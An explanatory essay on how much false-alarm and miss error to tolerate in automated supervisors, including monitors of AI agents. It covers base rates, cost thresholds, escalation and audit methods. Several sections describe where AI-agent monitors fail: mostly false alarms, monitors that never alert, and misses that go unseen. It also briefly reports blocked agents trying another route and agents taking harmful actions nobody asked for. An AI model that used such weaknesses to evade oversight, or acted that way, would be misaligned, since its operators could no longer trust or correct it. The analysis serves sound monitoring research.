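# How much error to tolerate from automated systems that supervise other automated systems

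## Automated supervisors and their two kinds of error

Automated supervision uses one computer system to check the actions of another. The supervisor examines each action and allows, flags or blocks it. Investment firms, banks, social media platforms and AI developers all run such supervisors. Every supervisor raises some false alarms over acceptable actions and misses some violations. Making a supervisor stricter usually reduces missed violations but adds false alarms, so its operator has to decide how much of each error to tolerate.

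In trading, a firm's algorithm sends orders to an exchange while a surveillance program searches those orders for signs of market manipulation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to run such a program over all their orders, and the United Kingdom kept the rule after leaving the EU. In payments, a bank's software scores transfers for signs of fraud or money laundering. If a US bank suspects unlawful activity, it must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report.

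Content moderation works on a larger scale. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, IT-Online reported, and automated systems detected and removed 178 million of those. The newest case is the supervision of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. A second model can judge an agent's action before it runs. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes this arrangement for the company's coding agent.

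Automated supervisors of algorithmic trading and AI agents watch machines, while those used in payment monitoring and content moderation watch both human and automated activity. A bank's software sees a customer's one-off transfer in the same stream as a company's scheduled payment run. TikTok also acted against 86 million fake accounts in the quarter when it removed those videos, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*. The same arithmetic of error applies to people and machines, but the consequences can differ a good deal. A wrongly blocked agent can try another route within seconds, while a person whose bank wrongly stops a payment may miss the rent.

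### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a supervised system takes a million actions, 100 of which are violations, and the supervisor examines every action. It raises an alarm on 90 of the violations and on 1% of the acceptable actions. Each action falls into one of four cells.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation | 90 (caught) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable action | 9,999 (false alarms) | 989,901 (rightly passed) | 999,900 |
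| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

A false alarm, or false positive, is an acceptable action that the supervisor flags or blocks. A miss, or false negative, is a violation that it lets through. Statisticians call them type I and type II errors, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) carries those names over to monitors of large language models. Five ratios follow from the table:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the supervisor flags: 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%.
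- The miss rate is the share of violations that it fails to flag: 10 out of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is one minus the miss rate, here 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are real violations: 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.
- The base rate is the share of all actions that are violations: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

It is easy to confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, because both have false alarms on top. The denominators are very different. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in the quarter described above, which is 4.8% of what it removed. But its removals came to only about 0.5% of uploads, so total uploads must have been somewhere near 37 billion, and the reinstated videos were roughly 0.02% of the acceptable ones. Either figure could appear in a press release as "the error rate". (Both are probably too low, since TikTok can reinstate only the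 videos whose removal it came to recognise as a mistake.)

Most supervisors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable actions. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated this with someone who calls everything with a large red nose a clown. That person will spot all the clowns, but will also mistake Rudolph the reindeer for one. Each threshold gives the supervisor a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, which together are its operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, from one that flags nothing to one that flags everything. The choice of threshold ought to depend on the consequences of each kind of error. Changing it only moves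 the operating point along the curve, so reducing false alarms and misses at the same time requires a better supervisor.

These figures also depend on what counts as one action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts one false alarm for a whole sequence of text if the monitor's score crosses the threshold at any step. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of detecting when AI agents leak information, the detector had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% for each call the agent made, but 59% of episodes (whole runs of an agent) contained at least one flag. If the flags had been independent, the figure would have been about 69%, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. The rate per call describes the workload if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but users will notice the rate per episode if a flag halts the agent.

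### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

The supervisor in the table sounds accurate, and more than 99 of every 100 alarms it raises are false. The cause is the size of the two groups. One per cent of 999,900 acceptable actions is a far larger number than 90% of 100 violations. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

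Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so they don't change when violations become rarer or more common, as long as the actions within each row stay similar in kind. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, rises as violations become more common. For the same supervisor, it would be 48% if one action in a hundred were a violation and 91% if one in ten were.

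The application to automated monitoring comes from intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, August 2000), Axelsson considered a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily and each touches about ten records, so he treated the log as 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%. If the detector catches every intrusion but has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share falls to around 2%, with a hundred false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than recall does.

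The table shows the same pattern. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would increase it to 8%. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the supervisor could raise only 90 false alarms in the million actions, or about one for every 11,000 acceptable actions.

The arithmetic of Axelsson's hypothetical network also applies to tests of AI monitors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of failed agent runs on a set in which 87% of the runs were failures, and nearly all of the detector's flags were correct. Its recall was 63% and its false-alarm rate was 10%. At those rates, its precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did. For this reason, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to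 predict an agent's misconduct, uses the formula above to compute precision at a base rate plausible for real deployment.

A detector can rank attacks above harmless runs fairly reliably and still raise mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. At a base rate of 2%, with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it still raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate and a description of the harmless runs.

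A supervisor with 0.9% precision still has some value. An action it flags is 89 times as likely to be a violation as one picked at random, and someone who reads all 10,089 alarms will find 90 of the 100 violations after looking at about 1% of the actions. But Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and had no experiments on intrusion detection to support it.

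### Why a person cannot check every action

Financial markets need automated supervisors because they are too fast and too large for people to check everything by hand, though manual checking is sensible at small volumes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), a rule from the US securities regulator, described orders travelling "in milliseconds or even microseconds", far faster than anyone can react. FINRA (2026), the body that oversees US brokers, reported that transactions in US exchange-listed shares averaged a record 111.95 million a day in 2025. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 39,000 people working eight-hour days. Transactions are also a small part of what surveillance must cover, because manipulation often involves orders that are never executed. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*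 (2026) cites 154 trillion recorded market events for 2024, up from 109 trillion two years before.

Online platforms have a similar problem of volume. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they must report their moderation decisions to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. It held 3.8 billion decisions from 180 days in 2026, or about 21 million a day, and platforms had made 43% of them without human involvement. The largest platforms may rely on automation more heavily. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million decisions from eight of them and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically.

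With AI agents the raw numbers are smaller, and the first limit is human attention. Coding agents have commonly asked their users to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day and approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. In a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused it, a recall of 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more prompts.

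Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But this lack of personal stake does not easily explain the decline within sessions, because it was the same at the first prompt as at the fiftieth. People who must check everything also have a miss rate, and it rises with the volume they review.

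People therefore come in at the end of the process, to review what the automated supervisor has flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite cybersecurity as a warning. Analysts there face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. At five minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need about 105 working days to check the 10,089 alarms in the table.

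### Blocking beforehand and flagging afterwards

A supervisor can check an action before or after it takes effect, and the same two error rates have different consequences in each case. The European trading rule requires both kinds of check. Before an order reaches the market, it must pass caps on value and size, as well as price collars, which automatically block or cancel orders outside set price limits. Afterwards, a surveillance program searches for manipulation, and its alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day.

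When a supervisor blocks, a false alarm immediately stops a legitimate action, and the party that wanted it bears the loss. To allow for this, the trading rule lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only exceptionally, for a specific trade, after the risk management function has verified the case and a designated person has authorised it. When a supervisor only flags, the legitimate action goes ahead and the false alarm mainly takes up a reviewer's time, at least until someone acts on the flag.

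For violations, blocking works better than flagging afterwards. A supervisor with 90% recall prevents 90% of violations if it blocks them and none if it flags them afterwards, though a flag may still allow someone to reverse the damage, punish the offender or stop the next attempt. That may be enough for a misleading quote in a market, but it does little for a deleted database or money that has already left the country. Content moderation often falls in between, since a platform may remove a video after some people have watched it but before many others do. Of the videos TikTok removed in South Africa, 94.9% were taken down within 24 hours of posting, IT-Online reported.

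Waiting gives a supervisor more information. A supervisor that blocks actions has to decide in the time available, knowing only what has happened so far, and some violations can't be detected at that point. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to give others a false impression of demand. Each order looks ordinary when it arrives, but the pattern of cancellations reveals the scheme. The European rule therefore requires surveillance systems to be able to replay past orders, and firms to check a suspicious sign against their other trading. A later decision can lower both error rates, but it allows the action to happen first.

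The same rule requires firms to review their surveillance systems at least once a year, including how well they minimise "false positive and false negative surveillance alerts". It sets no acceptable rate for either. Even with the best supervisor a firm can get, no threshold will minimise both errors, so the rule leaves the firm to choose the balance between them. The firm will not necessarily bear the consequences of a bad choice. A miss may hurt other traders, a false alarm may hurt a client, and in some fields a legal safe harbour shields the party that made the error. For any automated supervisor, one therefore has to ask who sets the two error rates, on what grounds, and who bears the consequences of each error.

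## Setting the alarm threshold from the cost of each error

The usual way to choose a threshold is to compare what the two errors cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is a violation, given what the supervisor knows about it. Call the cost of a false alarm $C_{FA}$ and the cost of a miss $C_{miss}$, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the action is acceptable, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. Letting the action through is a mistake only if it is a violation, so the expected cost of that is $p\,C_{miss}$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_{miss}$, which rearranges to

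$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the supervisor should flag an action when the chance that it is unacceptable exceeds 50%. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the supervisor should flag even an action that is 99% likely to be acceptable. On average, flagging 100 such actions causes 99 false alarms and prevents one miss, which would be as bad as 200 false alarms.

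Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. He pointed out that the decision depends on only one number, which in the simple version is the ratio of the two costs. An operator therefore only has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, without pricing either error in money. That number changes with the stakes, which is why *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant".

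### Adding the base rate

The rule needs a real probability, and many supervisors produce a score that isn't one. It helps to separate the evidence about an action from the base rate. Bayes' theorem turns the rule into a likelihood-ratio test, which *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives in this form, with $x$ for the evidence and $\pi$ for the base rate:

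$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{violation})}{P(x \mid \text{acceptable})} > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The left side is the probability that a violation produces such evidence, divided by the probability that an acceptable action does. For the supervisor in the previous section's table, with a base rate of 0.01% and a miss 200 times as costly as a false alarm, this ratio must be at least 9,999/200, or about 50, to justify acting on an alarm. That supervisor raised an alarm on 90% of violations and 1% of acceptable actions, a ratio of 90, so its alarms were worth acting on even though more than 99 in 100 were false. If a false alarm costs one unit, its 9,999 false alarms cost 9,999 units and its 90 catches saved 18,000. If violations were ten times rarer, the required ratio would be about 500, and acting on the same alarms would cost more than it saved.

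This calculation averages over all the alarms, but the best threshold depends on those with the weakest evidence. The supervisor should lower its threshold only until the evidence in the next case just meets the required ratio. A set of alarms can be worthwhile on average and still include many near the threshold that aren't.

A supervisor's scores also depend on the base rate in its training data. Real violations are scarce, so developers often train on a mixture that is half violations, which makes the scores too high in deployment. Elkan worked out how to correct them for the true base rate. If that rate is 0.01%, a raw score of 98% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.5%. Applying the 0.5% threshold directly to the raw scores would flag almost everything.

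The same algebra gives the range of cost ratios over which a supervisor is worth having. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue AI agents, compared a language-model judge with a pattern-matching guard. The judge caught 95.4% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and the guard caught 86% with a false-alarm rate of 78%. At the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, following the judge costs less than ignoring it or blocking every action if a miss costs between about 0.7 and 230 times as much as a false alarm. For the guard, that range is about 10 to 18. Below that range, the operator would do better to switch the guard off, and above it, to block every action.

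### Fixing a ceiling when the costs are unknown

Often nobody can state the cost ratio. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, offered an approach that does without it. They gave up on knowing whether each particular hypothesis was true and looked for rules of behaviour under which "we shall not be too often wrong". The user fixes how often the test may reject a true hypothesis, say once in a hundred times, and then picks the test that rejects false ones most often within that limit. For a supervisor, this means

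$$\text{maximise recall, subject to a false-alarm rate of at most } \alpha.$$

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, treats the problem for monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations as minimising misses under a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the reverse for cases where misses are the more serious mistake, capping the miss rate and minimising false alarms. In both versions the best rule is still a likelihood-ratio test, but the ceiling, rather than the costs and the base rate, determines the cut-off.

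A ceiling on the false-alarm rate works better when the base rate is unknown or can change suddenly, for example because attackers decide how often to attack. An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate from acceptable actions alone, which are plentiful. A ceiling also suits an operator with a fixed number of reviewers, or one whose managers can't agree on the costs. The cost rule works better when errors are frequent enough for the operator to estimate their costs, the base rate is roughly known and the scores can be converted into probabilities. Unlike a ceiling, it can also show that the supervisor shouldn't intervene at all.

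Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested a conventional ceiling against costs. They monitored simulated robots controlled by two AI models, and each alarm stopped the robot, reset it and started a new attempt. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good one wastes a reset. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still pays for itself is

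$$f^{*} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{average saving per failed attempt}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that fail. They set one monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms, a conventional target. The break-even rates turned out to be 1.01% for one robot model and 0.45% for the other, and the monitor's actual rates on new attempts were 7.25% and 7.04%. Even a perfect monitor that recognised every failure immediately could have afforded only 2.0% to 3.3%.

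These numbers assume that one reset costs as much as ten typical successful attempts. For the first robot model, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied that cost from two to twenty attempts, and the monitor still cost more than it saved. The response to an alarm mattered more. With the same monitors, using a scripted recovery move instead of a full reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. The cost of a false alarm therefore depends heavily on what the alarm triggers, and an operator can often reduce it without improving the supervisor. But when the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost directly, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on new attempts.

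A false-alarm ceiling can also produce a silent supervisor, and with less justification. A supervisor that never raises an alarm meets any such ceiling. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trained monitors to warn of failing AI agents and allowed them a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Of 48 monitor runs, 25 never raised an alert on any test case. Their scores were coarse, and successful agents reached the highest risk level so often that raising alerts even at that level alone would have exceeded the ceiling.

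### Acting or escalating

The costs change slightly when an alarm sends the action to a person. The person's time costs the same whether or not the action was wrong, so catching a real error is no longer free. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, modelled a language model that makes a decision and then chooses whether to carry it out or hand it over. In effect, the model supervises itself. If $q$ is the probability that its decision is correct, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong one and $c_\ell$ the cost of the person's labour, acting has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c_w$ and escalating costs $c_\ell$. The model should escalate when

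$$q < 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate whenever it puts the chance of error above 25%. The first formula would have set that threshold at 20%. At a ratio of 200, the two formulas give almost the same threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models, none of them among today's strongest, real decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each prompt included a prediction rule and its accuracy, so the right choice followed from the formula. At a cost ratio of four, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62% of the time. Telling it the cost ratio raised that to only 64%, and letting it reason at length made no difference alone, but doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the calculation brought it to almost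 100%, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on.

That success depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the fine-tuned model fell to about 84% because it made up a figure. The original models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. This bias shifts the threshold just as a wrong cost ratio would. If a model overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points and escalates when its estimate is below 75%, it escalates only when its actual accuracy is below 65%.

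Accurate probabilities don't guarantee a useful supervisor either. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) priced a wrongly routed support ticket at five times the cost of asking a person, which gives a confidence threshold of 80%. The study first adjusted the language models' scores to behave more like probabilities. Seven of the eight set-ups then routed none of the 1,000 test tickets automatically, because no score reached 80%. The eighth routed 19, all correctly, and saved 1.9% of the cost of sending everything to people.

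An operator can also derive the costs from its own accounts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026, most of them at the company Zefr) studied when a person should check a language model's moderation verdicts. It estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' pay and the cost of an error from the customers the company would lose, leaving out any harm to the public. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so by the act-or-escalate rule it is worth paying for only if the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

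But their cost formula adds a cost for every error that gets through and also subtracts one for every error that a review prevents. This counts the same error twice and moves the break-even point to 32%. In practice they picked the threshold by trial on a validation set, and it came out near 50%. Elkan had warned about mixing baselines in this way, using a well-known German loan dataset as his example. The dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal.

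### The price of catching a few more violations

In practice the choice is often between two ready-made arrangements, one of which catches more and raises more false alarms. The cost rule then gives a break-even ratio. The stricter arrangement is cheaper if

$$\frac{C_{miss}}{C_{FA}} > \frac{\text{rise in false-alarm rate}}{\text{fall in miss rate}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured such a trade-off in language models that check other models' work. Five supervisors judged restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Some recommendations were correct and others had a planted error, and the supervisors could always see the evidence that exposed the error. The researchers varied the trace, a written account of how the recommending model claimed to have checked its answer. Moving from no trace to a detailed one cut the miss rate from 1.4% to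 zero and raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The supervisors' ability to tell good work from bad hardly changed, so the detailed trace mostly moved them along the curve towards rejection.

For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the detailed trace prevents seven misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than fifteen times as much as a false alarm. This ratio is uncertain because a 1.4% miss rate in that part of the experiment represents only about four misses in 285 judgments. The rise in false alarms is much better established, though it varies by model. With the most elaborate trace, one open-weight model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude Opus models' rates rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The reviews lacked labels showing which restaurant each one described. Restoring those labels is much easier than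 settling the cost ratio, and it cut the worst model's rate from 96% to 65%.

*The More the Better* (Liu, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of three on 300 synthetic credit memos. The single agent checked all six requirements in one call, and each team member checked two. With three of the four models tested, the team caught 4 to 12 percentage points more of the defects and raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 9 points. With the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the single agent caught 99.4% of the defects with no false alarms, and the team did slightly worse on both. The table gives the break-even ratios for different base rates, including those that follow from Chen and colleagues' figures.

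| Stricter arrangement | 37% violations | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team, Qwen3.5 9B (Liu) | 1.3 | 15 | 38 | 77 |
| Team, Qwen3.5 27B (Liu) | 1.2 | 13 | 34 | 68 |
| Team, Claude Haiku 5.5 (Liu) | 0.4 | 4 | 11 | 22 |
| Detailed trace (Chen and colleagues) | 26 | 285 | 735 | 1,485 |

Liu's memos had a defect in 37% of the checks, far more than real memos would, and at that rate the team looks much better than the single agent. At a rate of 1%, the team is better only if a missed defect costs at least 22 to 77 times as much as a false alarm. This break-even ratio is very uncertain, and for Qwen3.5 27B at a rate of 2% it could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 134. Beating one run of the single agent is also not enough to justify using the team. Liu also ran the single agent three times and flagged a defect if most of the runs, or any of them, reported it. At a base rate of 2%,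 one of those two rules had a lower total cost than the team at every cost ratio he tried, from 1 to 200.

### Reading the cost ratio from a threshold

The formula also works in reverse. Someone who flags actions above a probability $t$ is behaving as if

$$\frac{C_{miss}}{C_{FA}} = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its systems needed before hiding comments as hostile. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reported a cut from 80% to 40%. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the threshold for the Palestinian market at 25%. At 80%, Meta was treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a hostile one left visible. At 40%, it was treating the hostile comment as one and a half times as bad, and at 25% as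 three times as bad, so the implied ratio changed by a factor of twelve between 80% and 25%.

This reading assumes that a score of 25% means a 25% chance of hostility. If Meta had tuned its scores to peacetime and the odds that a comment was hostile then rose twelvefold, a score of 25% would have meant an 80% chance, and Meta could have lowered the threshold without changing its priorities. Meta's explanation suggests that its priorities did change. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a similar cut to the threshold of a classifier for graphic violence. Meta made that cut to put safety first, accepting more wrongful removals.

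DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated a threshold for each of their eight models by finding the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, which fits treating an error as about twice as costly as a review. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, which fits treating an error as about eleven times as costly. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted threshold was above 100%, so no cost ratio could explain its behaviour. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a company that replaces one model with another may considerably change its tolerance for error without anyone deciding to.

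### When the two errors do not share a scale

The main objection to the cost rule is that some errors can't be weighed against each other. A wrongful block may violate someone's rights and a miss may lead to deaths, and it's hard to say how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one miss. The Oversight Board reasoned partly in this way. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary and proportionate restrictions, but held that safety concerns didn't justify erring towards removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Yet it also observed that such removals can keep people in the affected area from information they need to stay safe. To that extent, both errors endanger safety and can be compared, and Meta had underestimated the harm of a false alarm.

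Rare disasters create a different difficulty, because a large enough loss outweighs everything else in the sum. In the previous section's table, 10 of the 989,911 actions that raised no alarm were violations. If a miss costs more than about 99,000 times as much as a false alarm, blocking those actions too minimizes the expected cost under the formula, so every action is blocked regardless of the supervisor's score. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the cost of a disaster that has never happened, and when the cost is this high, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the threshold about tenfold.

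Defenders of the rule can rightly answer that every threshold implies some ratio, so refusing to choose one only hides the choice. But that doesn't justify any particular ratio. Neyman and Pearson wrote that mathematics could be used to control the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". They compared the problem to a court deciding how readily to convict, where the answer depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on current ethical views.

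An operator could instead set a limit on each error rate, which avoids comparing the two errors. This also rules out the silent supervisor, which would miss everything. Liu measured five arrangements on each of four models, which allows a rough test of this approach. If the limits are 5% false alarms and 10% misses, all five arrangements pass on Claude Sonnet 5.5, one passes on Claude Haiku 5.5 and none passes on either Qwen model. When no arrangement meets both limits, the operator knows to find a better supervisor or not to automate the decision. But an operator who must use Qwen3.5 27B would still have to compare the two errors to choose between 4.8% false alarms with 16% misses and 17.4% false alarms with 4.4% misses.

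A ceiling on the average false-alarm rate can also hide a group that bears most of the false alarms. Gao describes a stricter version in which the rate must stay under the ceiling in every group. This would have mattered at Meta, where an audit commissioned by the company judged its Arabic classifiers likely to be less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. The stricter ceiling would tend to require a higher threshold for a dialect with lower accuracy, but Meta lowered the threshold.

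Finding enough cases is difficult. By Gao's calculation, certifying a 5% ceiling with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent acceptable cases, and each group would need its own set. One of his data sets had 23 in total, too few even for a 10% ceiling. Setting a similar limit on misses for each kind of violation would require known examples of every kind, and there are hardly any of rare disasters.

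Severity tiers deal with the swamping problem more directly, by giving actions with larger possible losses a lower threshold. Elkan's example is a bank that approves card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the profit on legitimate payments grows with the amount too.

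The threshold has no such floor if the possible loss grows and the value of the acceptable action doesn't. An AI agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records may destroy the business, while a legitimate deletion saves a little storage. For such actions, the threshold can fall so low that the supervisor should hold every one until a person approves it. Tiers at least limit that rule to the actions that need it. If 1,000 actions in a million could cause a disaster, checking those for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, and the other 999,000 can keep an ordinary threshold.

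Of the three replies, only tiers stop a possible disaster from setting the threshold for everything else, but they depend on recognising the dangerous actions beforehand. If a program sorts the actions and puts 1% of the dangerous ones in the wrong tier, ten of the 1,000 will face only the ordinary threshold. Fixed rules, such as holding every transfer above a certain sum, are easier to check, but a payer can get around that rule by splitting one large transfer into small ones.

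## Measuring false alarms and misses

A threshold rule needs error rates, and false alarms are much easier to count than misses. A false alarm usually leaves a trace, because the supervisor records the alarm and somebody has a reason to dispute it. For example, a reviewer closes the alert as harmless, a user appeals a post's removal, or a blocked AI agent tries another route. A miss leaves the same record as an action the supervisor rightly passed. People discover some misses through the harm they cause, as when a customer notices a fraudulent payment. Violations without an obvious victim, such as manipulative trading orders or an agent copying a password it didn't need, may never be discovered.

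Operators don't learn of every false alarm. Many people never appeal, and a bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent. But all the false alarms are among the flagged actions, so reviewing a few hundred alarms gives a fair estimate of how many there are. Misses are harder to estimate because they are scattered among all the other actions. An operator who hears about most of the false alarms but few of the misses will be tempted to raise the threshold too far, because each increase reduces the number of errors it knows about.

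### Reviewing actions that raised no alarm

The most direct way to estimate misses is to have people check a random sample of unflagged actions. This requires no assumptions about what violations look like, as long as the reviewers can recognise one. It works well when misses are common, but they are often rare. The supervisor in the first section's table missed 10 violations among 989,911 unflagged actions. An audit of 1,000 of these would find no violations 99% of the time. That result would show, with 95% confidence, only that violations make up no more than about 0.3% of unflagged actions. The supervisor caught 90 violations and could have missed almost 3,000, so its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. To show with the same confidence that recall was at least 80%, the operator would have to audit about 132,000 actions without finding a miss, which would take 11,000 hours at five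 minutes each.

The reviewers would also have to be almost perfect. If they mistook one acceptable action in a thousand for a violation, they would report about 990 false misses and at most 10 real ones in an audit of all 989,911 actions. This is the same base-rate problem that the supervisor has. A second, more careful review of each apparent miss would remove most of the false ones.

Below-threshold testing makes better use of reviewers' time by having them check a sample of cases that scored just under the alarm threshold, where misses should be more common. Suppose that six of the ten misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions. Reviewing all 10,000 would find six misses, while a random audit of the same size would probably find none. The result also helps in setting the threshold. Lowering it to include these actions would catch six more violations and add 9,994 false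 alarms, or about 1,666 for each miss avoided. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should stay where it is.

This method can't find violations that scored very low or that the supervisor never scored, so finding few misses just under the threshold doesn't imply there are few overall. An operator can partly correct for this by also reviewing one in a hundred of the lower-scoring actions and counting each miss found there as a hundred. The resulting estimate is right on average but varies widely. In the example, where the true number of misses is ten, the estimate would be six about 96% of the time and at least 106 otherwise.

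Examining flagged cases more closely doesn't show how much harm went unflagged. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved commands by hand, and in 2.4% of those under auto mode, Anthropic's automated supervisor. These percentages leave out any harm that the pipeline failed to flag. The comparison could also reverse if the pipeline flags the two groups at different rates. If it flagged 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the auto mode ones, flagged sessions with such actions would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

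### Planting known violations

An operator can create violations and count how many the supervisor catches, instead of searching for rare misses. It can create enough test cases to keep the sampling error small. In the study with paid testers described in the first section, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands, a miss rate of 11%. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 13% if the cases were independent. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company.

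These figures are miss rates for planted cases. They apply to real violations only if those are about as hard to detect, and the planted commands in the first test were clearly dangerous. Planted cases also don't measure how common real violations are, so they give the share that the supervisor misses but not the number.

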